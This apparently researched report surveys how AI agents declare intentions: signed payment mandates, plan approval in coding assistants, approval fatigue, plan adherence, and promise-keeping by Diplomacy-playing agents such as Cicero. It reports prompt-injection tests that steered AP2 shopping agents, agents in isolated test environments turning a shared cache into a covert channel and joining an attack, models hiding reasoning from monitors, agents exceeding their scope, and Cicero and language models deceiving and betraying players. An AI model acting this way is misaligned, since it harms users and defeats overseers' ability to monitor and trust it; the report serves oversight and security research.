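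For some agents, Sato's draft also requires the gateway to approve an expected outcome before the session starts, on the authority of a person it recognises. But this outcome is a state, such as "paid", and the company's system would mark the invoice "paid" no matter which account received the money.

A user's signature protects less if the agent reads a line planted by a fraudster before it drafts the mandate. The draft could then name the fraudster as payee, and a manager who approves fifty mandates a day might not notice. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, points out that the user does not sign the product data, messages and tool results that shape a mandate.

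### Passing the user's limits to other agents

Agents often hand parts of a job to other agents, and the user's limits have to go with it. *Intent Provenance Protocol (IPP)* (Haberkamp, 2026) proposes a token that carries these limits. A person signs the first token, and any agent that passes work on must issue a new one with the same limits or tighter ones. The receiving agent must check that the limits have not been loosened, so that a hijacked agent cannot give its helper more power than the person granted. *The Intent Token* (Williams, 2026) also proposes limits that a person declares and signs before an agent acts. Both documents are individual drafts, like Sato's.

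Haberkamp's token contains the person's goal in plain language, but only for information. Software enforces the structured entries, such as which accounts the agent may use, the largest single payment it may make and a list of forbidden actions. Each agent also adds a signed note on whether its action was within the limits, but Haberkamp warns that this does not replace an independent check.

Haberkamp's main example shows how much depends on the limits. A finance director asks an assistant to move idle balances into short-term government debt, and its helpers make eleven transfers totaling $340 million. Haberkamp asks whether the director meant this or only said it, and claims that her protocol can answer with "cryptographic precision". Her sample token for a similar task caps each transfer at $50 million but sets no limit on the total. Eleven transfers averaging $31 million could all comply,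 so the signatures would prove only that the director had allowed them, not that the director had wanted them.

### What the tests show

Sato reports no deployment, test or measurement of the Intent Declaration Primitive, and Haberkamp reports none for her protocol. AP2 is further along, with published code and sample agents. Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, in a move announced on 28 April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A FIDO working group is using Google's and Mastercard's contributions as a basis for new specifications.

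AP2's designers assume that nobody can prevent prompt injection. According to AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations*, developers should treat every agent as a possible attacker and rely on the limits to contain the damage. In *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) tested how well this works by planting text in product descriptions. They mostly used the small Gemini models that AP2's sample agents run on by default.

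| What the planted text made the agent do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fetch another user's payment details | 90% |
| Put together a basket that differed from what the user was shown | 56% |
| Choose a dearer product because of a claim about stock or its place in a product line | 73.3% |

The signatures were valid throughout, but they only protected the purchase from tampering and did not cover the agent's choice of what to buy. The third attack is the hardest to stop because it contains no instruction for a model to reject. It worked on all seventeen Google models tested, but succeeded only 1.2 per cent of the time against a model from another company.

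Part of the weakness was in the sample code. The sample agent for purchases with the user present set no limits, and the protocol's software treats an empty list of limits as satisfied. The sample agent for purchases without the user present did set a list of payees and a range of amounts. Developers who copy the first agent get signatures without the containment that the designers rely on.

Louck and colleagues also built a defence that compares each basket with the products on display and prevents the agent from accessing other users' details. It blocked the first two attacks without false alarms. For the third, it could only prompt the user to confirm spending they had not authorised. That step is unnecessary if the user has stated a budget, so a precise limit did more here than a better explanation from the agent would have.

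### Delay, boilerplate and sensitive logs

Checking a signature takes little time. Louck and colleagues cite a time of about 3.8 milliseconds for software that ties a mandate to a single transaction. Writing the declaration probably takes much longer. Suppose a model produces 100 tokens, or pieces of words, per second, and a token averages four characters. A goal and a reason of the maximum length would then take almost four seconds. That delay is minor for one invoice, but an agent that takes 50 steps would spend about three minutes on declarations. Shorter declarations would reduce the delay. Sato also allows a thin version without a goal, reason or confidence, which is faster to write but omits most of what an auditor would want to read.

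Short declarations can easily become boilerplate. "Paying the invoice in line with company procedure" would pass the gateway's checks on every payment, because only retries have to be specific. After a few thousand entries like this, reviewers would have little reason to read them. A company could get more from requiring references to a purchase order and a delivery note, which software can look up. Sato has an optional field for references to earlier log entries that could serve a similar purpose.

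Detailed reasons can reveal confidential information, such as a takeover plan, a dispute with a supplier or an employee's illness. Sato forbids personal information in the goal and the reason, and suggests that the gateway scan the goal for it. But if the supplier is a freelance translator, the rule may exclude the payee's name, which an auditor would need. If nobody can alter the log, it is also hard to remove a detail that was included by mistake.

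AP2 reduces this risk by giving each party only the parts of a mandate it needs. The merchant receives the checkout mandate, the payment provider receives the payment mandate, and a code links the two. In a dispute, the parties can combine the two mandates to show what the user approved.

### The claim about European law

Sato also claims that the Intent Declaration Primitive satisfies Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which covers record-keeping for high-risk AI systems. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial changes, and that help providers and users monitor the system. For remote biometric identification, the Article sets minimum contents for the logs, including when each use began and ended and who verified the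 result.

Article 12 does not mention goals, reasons, confidence or signatures, and it does not require an entry before each action. *Record Keeping*, a guide to complying with the Act, notes that the law gives no specific guidance on what data to record. A company could therefore comply without any declarations of intent.

Declarations might still form part of a good log. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough where people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear delegation or poor oversight. Declarations alone would not be enough either, because a system can become risky between actions, for example when its input data gradually change, and a log of declared actions might not show this.

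The accounts agent probably falls outside Article 12, since paying suppliers is not among the high-risk uses the Act lists. For systems the article does cover, the duty starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type.

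## AI assistants that show a plan to the user for approval

Sato's gateway compares an agent's declaration with a written policy. Many AI assistants instead show their plan to the user, who can change or refuse it before work starts. The user has to judge whether the plan is sound and, later, whether the assistant kept to it.

### Approving a plan and approving each step

Suppose the owner of an online shop notices that her website promises deliveries on bank holidays. She asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix this and switches it to plan mode. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent can then read files and run commands to explore the code, but it normally can't edit anything until she approves a plan. It might propose this one:

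1. Correct the date calculation in the file dates.py.
2. Add a test that places an order just before a bank holiday.
3. Run all the tests.

The owner can open the plan in a text editor and change it, for example to cover regional holidays. She can also tell the agent to keep planning. If she approves the plan, she chooses whether to review each edit herself or use auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions.

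xAI's coding agent works in a similar way. As xAI's *Plan Mode* describes, it explores the code, drafts a plan and shows the user a preview before it edits anything. The agent can also start planning without being told to if a task looks ambiguous. xAI recommends plans for unclear requirements and major restructuring, but not for obvious bug fixes.

Both products use agreement-seeking, because the user can accept or refuse the proposal. The older method is to ask permission for each step. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network.

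A plan shows how the steps fit together, and the owner can object before the agent has wasted any work. But its wording is general, so a step like "Run all the tests" could involve a command that wipes a database.

A permission prompt shows the exact command, but not always its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script. Approving it lets any code in the script run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a user needs may not be in the action itself. Copying a customer list into a folder is harmless unless a later step publishes the folder.

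### Plausible plans that misled users

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people improve an assistant's work by taking part in it. The researchers divided 248 people into four groups. One could edit the assistant's plan, one could correct its actions as it carried out the plan, one could do both, and one could do neither. Everyone worked on the same six everyday tasks in a simulation, with an assistant that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo. The researchers chose three tasks for which the assistant's plan was flawed and three for which it was correct.

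The first column of figures shows how many people in the two groups that could not edit the plan trusted it. The other columns show how often the task ended with the correct result.

| Task | Original plan | Trusted the plan | Neither | Edit plan only | Correct actions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 80–89% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79–89% | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
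| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90–97% | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94–97% | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 84–87% | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 87% | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

People who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones exactly as often as the correct ones, 87 per cent of the time on average. In the clearest case, the currency task, the user wanted two transactions. The plan put both into one step, and the software turned each step into a single action, so the second transaction never happened. The unedited plan failed every time, yet at least 80 per cent of people trusted it.

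The other two flawed plans are weaker evidence that users misplaced their trust. He and colleagues counted trust in them as a mistake, but the plan for the credit card bill led to the right result 78 per cent of the time without any help, so someone who expected it to work was usually right.

Editing fixed a few of the currency plans but made some good plans worse. The assistant set alarms successfully 75 per cent of the time when people could only edit the plan, compared with 95 per cent when they could not intervene. Correcting actions helped most with the trip to Japan, where the plan was right but the assistant often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. Overall, taking part did not consistently improve results, and it made the work more demanding and left people less confident.

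Users could approve a good plan and still get a bad result. About a third of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan went wrong, mostly because the assistant filled in a wrong detail or failed to produce a valid action.

GPT-3.5-turbo is an old model, and current ones would probably avoid most of these errors. The participants were also paid online workers doing someone else's errands, with a bonus of 5 pence for each good plan or correct result, so the shop owner has more reason to read carefully than they did. But a better model's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and after a long run of good plans she could stop checking, much as pedestrians may stop watching the car when its lights have been accurate.

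### What the user knows and the agent doesn't

Microsoft's Magentic-UI, a research system for web tasks, lets the user edit the plan, take over the browser and answer questions during the task. *Magentic-UI* (2025) reports that the system completed 30.3 per cent of 162 test questions alone and 51.9 per cent with a user's help.

Language models played the users in this test. The simulated user that produced the 51.9 per cent score had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person. It also supplied the final answer when the system gave none, which happened in 18 per cent of tasks. When a more capable model played the user without the extra information, the score rose to only 42.6 per cent. The test shows that an agent does better with help from a user who knows more, but not how much reviewing the plan contributed.

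The researchers also watched 12 people use the system for an hour. The participants often edited plans, usually to add their own preferences. Adding preferences may be the best use of plan approval, because the shop owner knows which regions she delivers to and the agent may not. The participants were less reliable at checking the system's work. One noticed that the system was looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

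### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This suggests that people look harder at plans, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes. Most permission prompts concern harmless commands that users should approve, and users may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds.

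Anthropic also reports a direct test in which a research company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier used in auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

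Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to make auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own code, so developers with more at stake might do better. But other research also finds that people tire of approving, which is called approval fatigue. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when in a hurry.

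*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. Some did so because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

Users who choose when an agent should ask can still approve actions that go too far. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), some participants wrote their own rules for what an agent could do and when it had to ask. Their agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, including 133 that the users had approved when asked. These participants saw fewer prompts about such actions than people using the other designs, but approved more of the actions.

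*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that review is hard partly because the user is trying to get a job done while also checking each step for accuracy, safety and later consequences. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans before execution as one way to move beyond approving or rejecting single actions. A plan takes longer to read than a single approval prompt, but it can replace dozens of prompts.

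### How many bad plans get through

Suppose a company's agents propose 1,000 plans a month and 5 per cent are bad. A reviewer stops 60 per cent of the bad plans and 10 per cent of the good ones. That means the reviewer stops 30 of the 50 bad plans and lets 20 go ahead. The reviewer also stops 95 of the 950 good plans, so about three quarters of the stopped plans are good.

If a reviewer checks N plans, of which a share b are bad, with a detection rate d and a false-alarm rate f, the reviewer lets N × b × (1 − d) bad plans go ahead and interrupts N × (1 − b) × f good ones.

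| Reviewer | Plans read | Bad plans stopped | Bad plans carried out | Good plans interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Careful: stops 60% of bad plans and 10% of good ones | 1,000 | 30 | 20 | 95 |
| Tired: stops 14% of bad plans and 2% of good ones | 1,000 | 7 | 43 | 19 |
| Selective: reads the 100 riskiest plans, and stops 80% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones | 100 | 32 | 18 | 6 |

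The tired reviewer's detection rate is close to that of Anthropic's testers, although the testers were judging commands and might have done better with plans. This reviewer would approve about 97 per cent of plans, which could make the agents seem to be working well.

The last row assumes that software can flag 100 risky plans, including 40 of the 50 bad ones. The other ten go ahead unread. The selective reviewer still lets through slightly fewer bad plans than the careful one and interrupts far less work. At one minute per plan, reading takes less than two hours instead of almost 17.

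*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same argument about single actions. A person asked to approve five actions may read each one, but by the three-hundredth request will probably approve out of habit. Asking more often can therefore make an agent less safe. How much asking less helps depends on how much the reviewer's attention improves. In the example, the selective reviewer must stop more than 75 per cent of the bad plans to do better than the careful one.

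### Does the agent follow its own plan?

Reviewing a plan does little good if the agent then does something else. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans and then act one step at a time, with the plan in view but nothing to enforce it. A program counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out, in the declared order, every step the program could check, even if it took other actions in between.

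| Type of task | Runs that kept the plan, by model |
|---|---|
| Simulated household jobs | 22–27% |
| Software repair | 12–25% |
| Web browsing, first test set | 28–45% |
| Web browsing, second test set | 42–68% |

Agents kept to longer plans less often. On the household jobs, they kept to 37 to 50 per cent of plans with four or five steps, but only 5 to 21 per cent of those with six or seven. Even a fairly reliable agent would do worse on longer plans. If it kept to each step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete 59 per cent of five-step plans as declared and 35 per cent of ten-step plans.

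These percentages are rough, because it is hard to tell whether an agent has followed a plan written in ordinary language. Two people judged 100 of the household runs and agreed only weakly, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The program agreed with each of them about as weakly.

Broad phases are much easier to check. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) studied 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models. The plan came from the agent's instructions, and the standard version was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, edit the code and test the result. When two people and a program sorted a sample of actions into these phases, their agreement was 0.99.

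Liu and colleagues score each run on the share of planned phases that the agent carried out, the share carried out in the right order, and whether the agent added phases of its own. Suppose the agent finds the code, edits it and submits the result without reproducing the bug or testing. It gets 0.5 for coverage and 0.5 for order because it carried out half the planned phases, and 1 on the third measure because it added none. The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, or about 0.63.

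A language model can also compare the plan with a record of the agent's actions. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) contains instructions for such a judge, which separately checks whether the agent followed any revised plan. A missed step counts as a failure even if the final answer is right. The result depends on the judge reading the plan and the record correctly.

Software can also make an agent follow its plan by giving it one step at a time. Oota and colleagues built several versions of this. With one model, success rose from 48 to 92 per cent on the household jobs and from 36 to 44 per cent on software repair. The best method for the household jobs tried several plans and picked the most promising result, so some of that improvement came from extra attempts.

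### Why a good agent sometimes departs from its plan

Keeping to a plan can sometimes make an agent's work worse. In some runs that Liu and colleagues examined, agents told to reproduce a bug wrote a faulty test for it, then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, the same models skipped the test and fixed the bug. The researchers warn that the models may have remembered the answers from training. Even so, an agent that learns that a step rests on a mistake should not carry it out just because the user approved it.

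Other departures from the plan look more like forgetting. When Liu and colleagues repeated the plan to the agent every five steps, all four models fixed more bugs. An adherence score alone can't distinguish an agent that changed course because it learned something from one that forgot the plan. Requiring the agent to declare the change and give a reason before acting on it helps, because a reviewer can then check the reason against what the agent had found.

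Deciding which changes need the user's approval is harder. Magentic-UI requires the user to approve every new plan. On one set of web puzzles, it made a new plan in 53 per cent of tasks, so this rule could cause many interruptions. Some participants also found it excessive to request a change and then have to approve the plan that included it.

A better rule would require new approval only for a material change, meaning one that might have led the user to refuse the original plan. Suppose the coding agent discovers that dates.py is correct and that the error comes from a list of holidays in a database, which the warehouse also uses to schedule staff.

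| What the agent now wants to do | Material? | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Read two more files | No | Carry on |
| Run the tests before the edit as well as after | No | Carry on |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a comment in dates.py | No | Carry on and report it at the end |
| Leave out the bank holiday test | Yes | Ask, because the owner may have relied on that check |
| Change the list that the warehouse uses | Yes | Ask, because the change affects other people |
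| Email customers about their new delivery dates | Yes | Ask, because nobody can unsend an email |

A change would also be material if it cost much more than planned or gave the owner a different result from the one she requested. The request for approval should show only what has changed and why, so she doesn't have to read the whole plan again. While the agent waits, it can continue work that she could easily undo, such as preparing the new list without installing it.

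The agent should not be the only judge of what is material, because it may not know that the warehouse uses the list. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the folders they had been given access to. A plan therefore needs limits that ordinary software can enforce, such as which files and databases the agent may change. Anthropic describes a simple version in the older side panel of its browser assistant, where the plan lists the websites that Claude will use and the user has to approve any others.

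Small changes can also add up to a large one. If the software compares each revision only with the one before, the agent could move far from what the owner approved without any single revision counting as a material change. The software should therefore compare each revision with the last plan she approved.

### Visible reasoning as an informal plan

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If the coding agent writes "the holiday list is wrong, so I will change it there", the owner learns its plan even though the agent never submitted it for approval. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) calls the chance to read such reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can detect misbehaviour far better than monitoring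 only its actions and answers.

Visible reasoning is most credible when a model needs to write out the steps to solve a hard problem, because leaving them out would make it perform worse. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Earlier work by OpenAI was also encouraging, because it found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their reasoning showed.

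Recent findings are less reassuring. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that models' ability to reason without writing it down rises closely with improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. If this is right, making models more capable may also make their visible reasoning less complete, even if no developer chooses to hide it.

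This weakens some uses of visible reasoning more than others. If the agent's reasoning mentions a change to the warehouse's list that the owner never approved, that is still a good reason to stop the agent. But reasoning that matches the approved plan is now weaker evidence that the agent intends nothing else. The institute says other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, so developers have good reason to keep monitoring it. They should also limit what the agent can change and compare its actions with the plan, since neither safeguard depends on the agent writing down everything it considers.

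## Game-playing agents that share plans or make promises

Games are useful for studying announcements because researchers can record every message and every move, then count how often they match. Teammates who share a score have no reason to lie, so researchers only need to ask whether sharing plans helps. Rivals often do have a reason to lie, so researchers can also study how often they break their word and what stops them.

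### Turning an imagined path into a message

Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh (2025), in *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts*, trained pairs of agents by trial and error to share out two goals on a square grid. An agent moves one cell at a time and sees only what is within two cells of it. The pair earns 1 point for standing on different goals, and loses 0.1 if both stand on the same goal and 0.01 for every step. They have 200 steps to succeed. At each step, an agent produces a message as follows:

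1. It combines what it sees with its teammate's last message into a list of numbers that summarises the situation.
2. It picks a possible next action with the same network that picks its real actions, and another network predicts the situation that would follow.
3. It repeats this until it has imagined three steps ahead.
4. A further network condenses the imagined steps into eight symbols, each from an alphabet of eight, and sends them to the teammate.

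The researchers compared these agents with silent ones and with agents that could send only a 0 or a 1, whose meaning they had to work out during training.

| Grid | No messages | 0 or 1 | Imagined path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | 0% | 30.8% | 99.9% |
| 15 × 15 | 0% | 12.2% | 96.5% |

The plan may not be the main reason for the huge gap. Eight symbols allow almost 17 million different messages, while the rival method allows only two. Hill and colleagues tried giving the rival method longer messages, but it then failed to learn. They did not compare intent-sharing with status-sharing by testing agents that used equally long messages to report what they could see. The silent agents were also a weak baseline. On the smaller grid, they learned to do worse than two agents wandering at random, which would land on both goals at once in roughly 3 per cent of attempts.

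Training rewards the agents only for the team's score, so the symbols don't have to describe the imagined path. An agent could instead use them to tell its teammate where it has seen a goal. The researchers don't report how often an agent followed the path it had imagined, and a person could not check by reading the messages.

### Sharing a spread of likely positions

*AID* (Lew, Cao and colleagues, 2025) studies teams of simulated robots that survey an unknown area, each with a limited distance to travel. If two robots survey the same spot, one has wasted part of its journey. Each robot therefore plans several moves ahead and shares the plan as a Gaussian distribution, a smooth hill on the map centred on the average of its planned positions and wider the more spread out they are. The other robots add these hills together and use the result when they plan their own moves.

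Five numbers describe such a hill, however long the plan is, but they leave out detail. If a robot plans to travel all the way around a pond, the average of its positions is in the middle of the water, so the hill is highest where the robot will never go. The hill also doesn't show when the robot will be in each place. It may be good enough for dividing up a survey, but a car could not use it to decide whether to pull out.

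The new method collected up to 17 per cent more information than the planners it had learned from, and ran four times as fast. But those planners also took account of teammates' plans, so the result suggests that the new method plans better and does not measure how much sharing plans helps.

### Coordinating without stating a plan

Agents may not need each other's plans if they can all see the state of the work. Rodriguez (2026) tested this in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, using small language models to fill a week's timetable of meeting rooms. Software scores each two-hour block for empty slots, double-bookings and uneven use of rooms. The agents never send each other messages. They propose changes to the worst blocks, and the software applies a change only if it improves the score. Credit for past improvements fades, so the agents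 eventually return to blocks they have already worked on.

Each method had 270 attempts, split equally between three levels of difficulty.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents work from the shared timetable | 86.7% | 43.3% | 15.6% | 48.5% |
| Agents discuss changes | 33.3% | 0% | 0% | 11.1% |
| One agent always works on the worst block | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
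| One agent takes blocks in a fixed order | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% |

These figures are weaker evidence against sharing plans than they look. On the easy problems, a single agent using the shared timetable solved 25 out of 30, as many as four agents did. Most of the benefit there must come from something other than coordination, probably from testing many changes and rejecting the bad ones. The timetable method also processed almost four times as much text per attempt as the discussions did. The agent that always worked on the worst block often got stuck on it, and changed nothing in two thirds of its runs. Rodriguez expects larger models to do better with every method without changing the ranking, but tested only models with up to 3 billion parameters. These are tiny by current standards and may be poor at discussion.

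The approach also depends on rejecting bad changes before they do harm. This is possible with a timetable, but two cars cannot try a merge and then undo it.

Agents can even coordinate without knowing that other agents are present. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, split a calculation between pairs of agents. In one run, an agent had to add up the digits of 659838, which makes 39, and its partner the digits of 861298, which makes 34. Both had to report the product, 1,326, but neither had the other's number. Each could save notes in a store that the instructions described as its own workspace, but which it actually shared with its partner and two other agents working on unrelated problems.

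With OpenAI's gpt-6-astra, both partners found the answer in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a second researcher ran the test on separately written software. When each agent had a private store, no pair succeeded in either version. Removing one ordinary sentence that told agents to check their workspace again before submitting reduced the number of runs in which any agent read another's entry from 50 to 1. In the original version of the main experiment, claude-sonnet-5 agents read each other's entries in only 2 of 50 runs, and gemini-3.1-pro-preview agents never did.

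An agent that saved "39" had not declared a plan or addressed anyone, so an overseer who read only the agents' messages would have found nothing. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a real case investigated by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI test environments that were meant to be isolated turned a shared software cache into a message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on it, about 700 of which took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Requiring agents to announce their plans would not expose a channel like this, but separating their storage and logging who writes to it might.

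### Promises between rivals

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private, write their orders in secret and then reveal them all at once. A player usually needs another's support to advance, but the rules do not enforce promises.

In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) built agents that negotiate with formal contracts instead of ordinary language. In one version, the only possible contract is an agreement not to attack each other next turn. In the other, an agent proposes exact moves for both sides, and a contract forms only if both choose the same proposal.

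An agent decides which contracts to seek by simulating the next turn under each one and estimating both sides' chances of winning. It then uses the Nash bargaining solution to choose the contract with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no contract. Suppose one contract would raise the agent's chance of winning by 6 percentage points and its partner's by 1, while another would raise each by 3. The products are 6 and 9, so the agent prefers the second contract, which its partner is also more likely to accept.

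When contracts were binding, agents that could agree on exact moves won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. Peace contracts, in which agents agreed only not to fight, gave a much smaller advantage of up to 56 per cent.

The researchers then let some agents, called "deviators", break their contracts. The more sophisticated type signs a contract, assumes its partner will keep it, and picks the best move for itself on that assumption. These deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their word. The deviators' promises, like Artemis's announcement in the stag hunt, are not self-signalling.

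### How punishment changes the calculation

One defence is to stop dealing with any agent that has broken a contract. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage, and in some line-ups removed it.

A stronger defence is to punish the deviator for the rest of the game. A punishing agent, which Kramár and colleagues call a sanctioning agent, scores each move by subtracting the deviator's chance of winning from its own. Suppose one move would give the agent a 20 per cent chance and the deviator 25 per cent, and another would give them 18 and 15. The scores are −5 and 3, so the agent chooses the second move, which lowers its own chance by 2 percentage points and the deviator's by 10. When punishing agents outnumbered deviators, the deviators won much less often than the punishing agents.

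The researchers also built a smarter deviator that keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate. They searched for the two thresholds at which it won most often against six punishing agents. With the best settings, the deviator kept 99.8 per cent of its peace contracts and 99.7 per cent of its contracts on exact moves. In the few games where it broke a contract, it did so late, on average at turn 82 of 101 in the peace version, and won 53 per cent of those games.

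Overall, the deviator won only 1.7 per cent more often than the punishing agents in the peace version and 1.0 per cent more often in the other. If every game had a single winner, a 1.7 per cent advantage would mean winning about 14.5 per cent of games instead of 14.3. Punishment left the deviator with little to gain from dishonesty but did not give it any preference for honesty.

The arrangement is not completely stable. Punishing others hurts an agent's own results, and more so when many agents break contracts, so an agent that kept learning might stop punishing and leave it to others. If enough agents did this, breaking contracts would become advantageous again. Kramár and colleagues suggest that repeated games against the same opponents, or a record of each agent's past behaviour, could help.

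### How Cicero tied its messages to its moves

Meta's Cicero played the full game against people, in ordinary English. As Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), it separated planning from writing:

1. A planning program predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far.
2. It chooses the best moves for Cicero. For the player Cicero is writing to, it chooses from the moves that player might plausibly make, taking the ones that help Cicero most.
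3. A language model writes a message to fit both sets of moves.
4. Filters discard messages that are nonsense, contradict the plan or would damage Cicero's prospects.

Cicero replanned whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of each turn it played its latest plan. In 40 online games against 82 people, it scored more than twice the human average. The players had not been told that they were facing an AI.

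Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". The design supports part of this claim, because Cicero bases its messages on the moves it intends to play that turn. In a test of 126 situations, experts judged 93 per cent of its unfiltered messages consistent with its plan. In a separate test, the filter for contradictions caught 65 per cent of them. These figures suggest that 2 or 3 per cent of messages would contradict the plan after filtering.

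But a message that was true when Cicero sent it could become false a minute later, because a conversation with another player might change the plan and Cicero was not required to send a correction. Its messages about later turns were even less reliable, because those moves came from a model that imitated human players and not from Cicero's own planning. The filters also removed some messages that would have revealed an attack, so Cicero could mislead a player by omission. And it did not account for how breaking its word might affect later relationships in the game, so the risk of losing an ally's trust could not deter it.

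### Did Cicero keep its word?

Peter Park and colleagues rejected the makers' account in *AI deception* (2024), a survey of AI systems that mislead people. In one of their examples, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. The example shows that Cicero could make a seriously misleading promise, but not how often it did.

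Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure broken commitments in 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. Their software translated each message into moves and compared these with the sender's final orders. If a player agreed to move to Sweden but attacked Norway instead, the software counted a broken commitment, even if the player had changed plans for an innocent reason.

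| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments detected | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to a person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to another Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were more deceptive than Cicero. However, they compare rates per message, and Cicero sent almost twice as many messages per game as a person did. The number of deceptions detected per player per game was nearly equal, at 1.3 for Cicero and 1.4 for people. The detector was also unreliable. In a test, only about half of the cases it flagged were real, and it missed about three in ten real cases. It could not recognise a broken alliance unless the promise named a particular move, so it might not count a vague assurance of protection like the one to England.

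Human players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. But their suspicions are weak evidence of lying, because they correctly identified only five of the 45 messages that human senders had marked as lies.

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages seem to have contributed little. When copies of Cicero played each other, the most useful kind of message added only about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Kramár and colleagues found a large benefit from binding contracts, so the benefit of communication may depend less on discussing moves than on being able to rely on what other players agree to do.

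### Checking a promise before the move

*Should I Trust You?* (2025) includes a method meant to detect false promises before the orders are revealed. It compares the moves promised in a message with the moves Cicero predicts the sender would make if nobody had talked, and warns the receiver if they differ.

This could expose an offer that makes no sense for the sender. But negotiators try to change each other's moves, so a useful promise often differs from what the sender would otherwise have done. A warning alone is therefore weak evidence of a lie, though it is a reason to ask what the sender gains by keeping the promise.

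### What language models say and what they do

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had models including OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 play France in 20 games each against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The models made promises, schemed and betrayed other players without being told to. The researchers also compared the aggression and reliability of Kimi-K2, Mistral-Small, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen3. Some models changed their strategies dramatically against stronger opponents, so a record of honesty against weak players may not carry over to a harder game.

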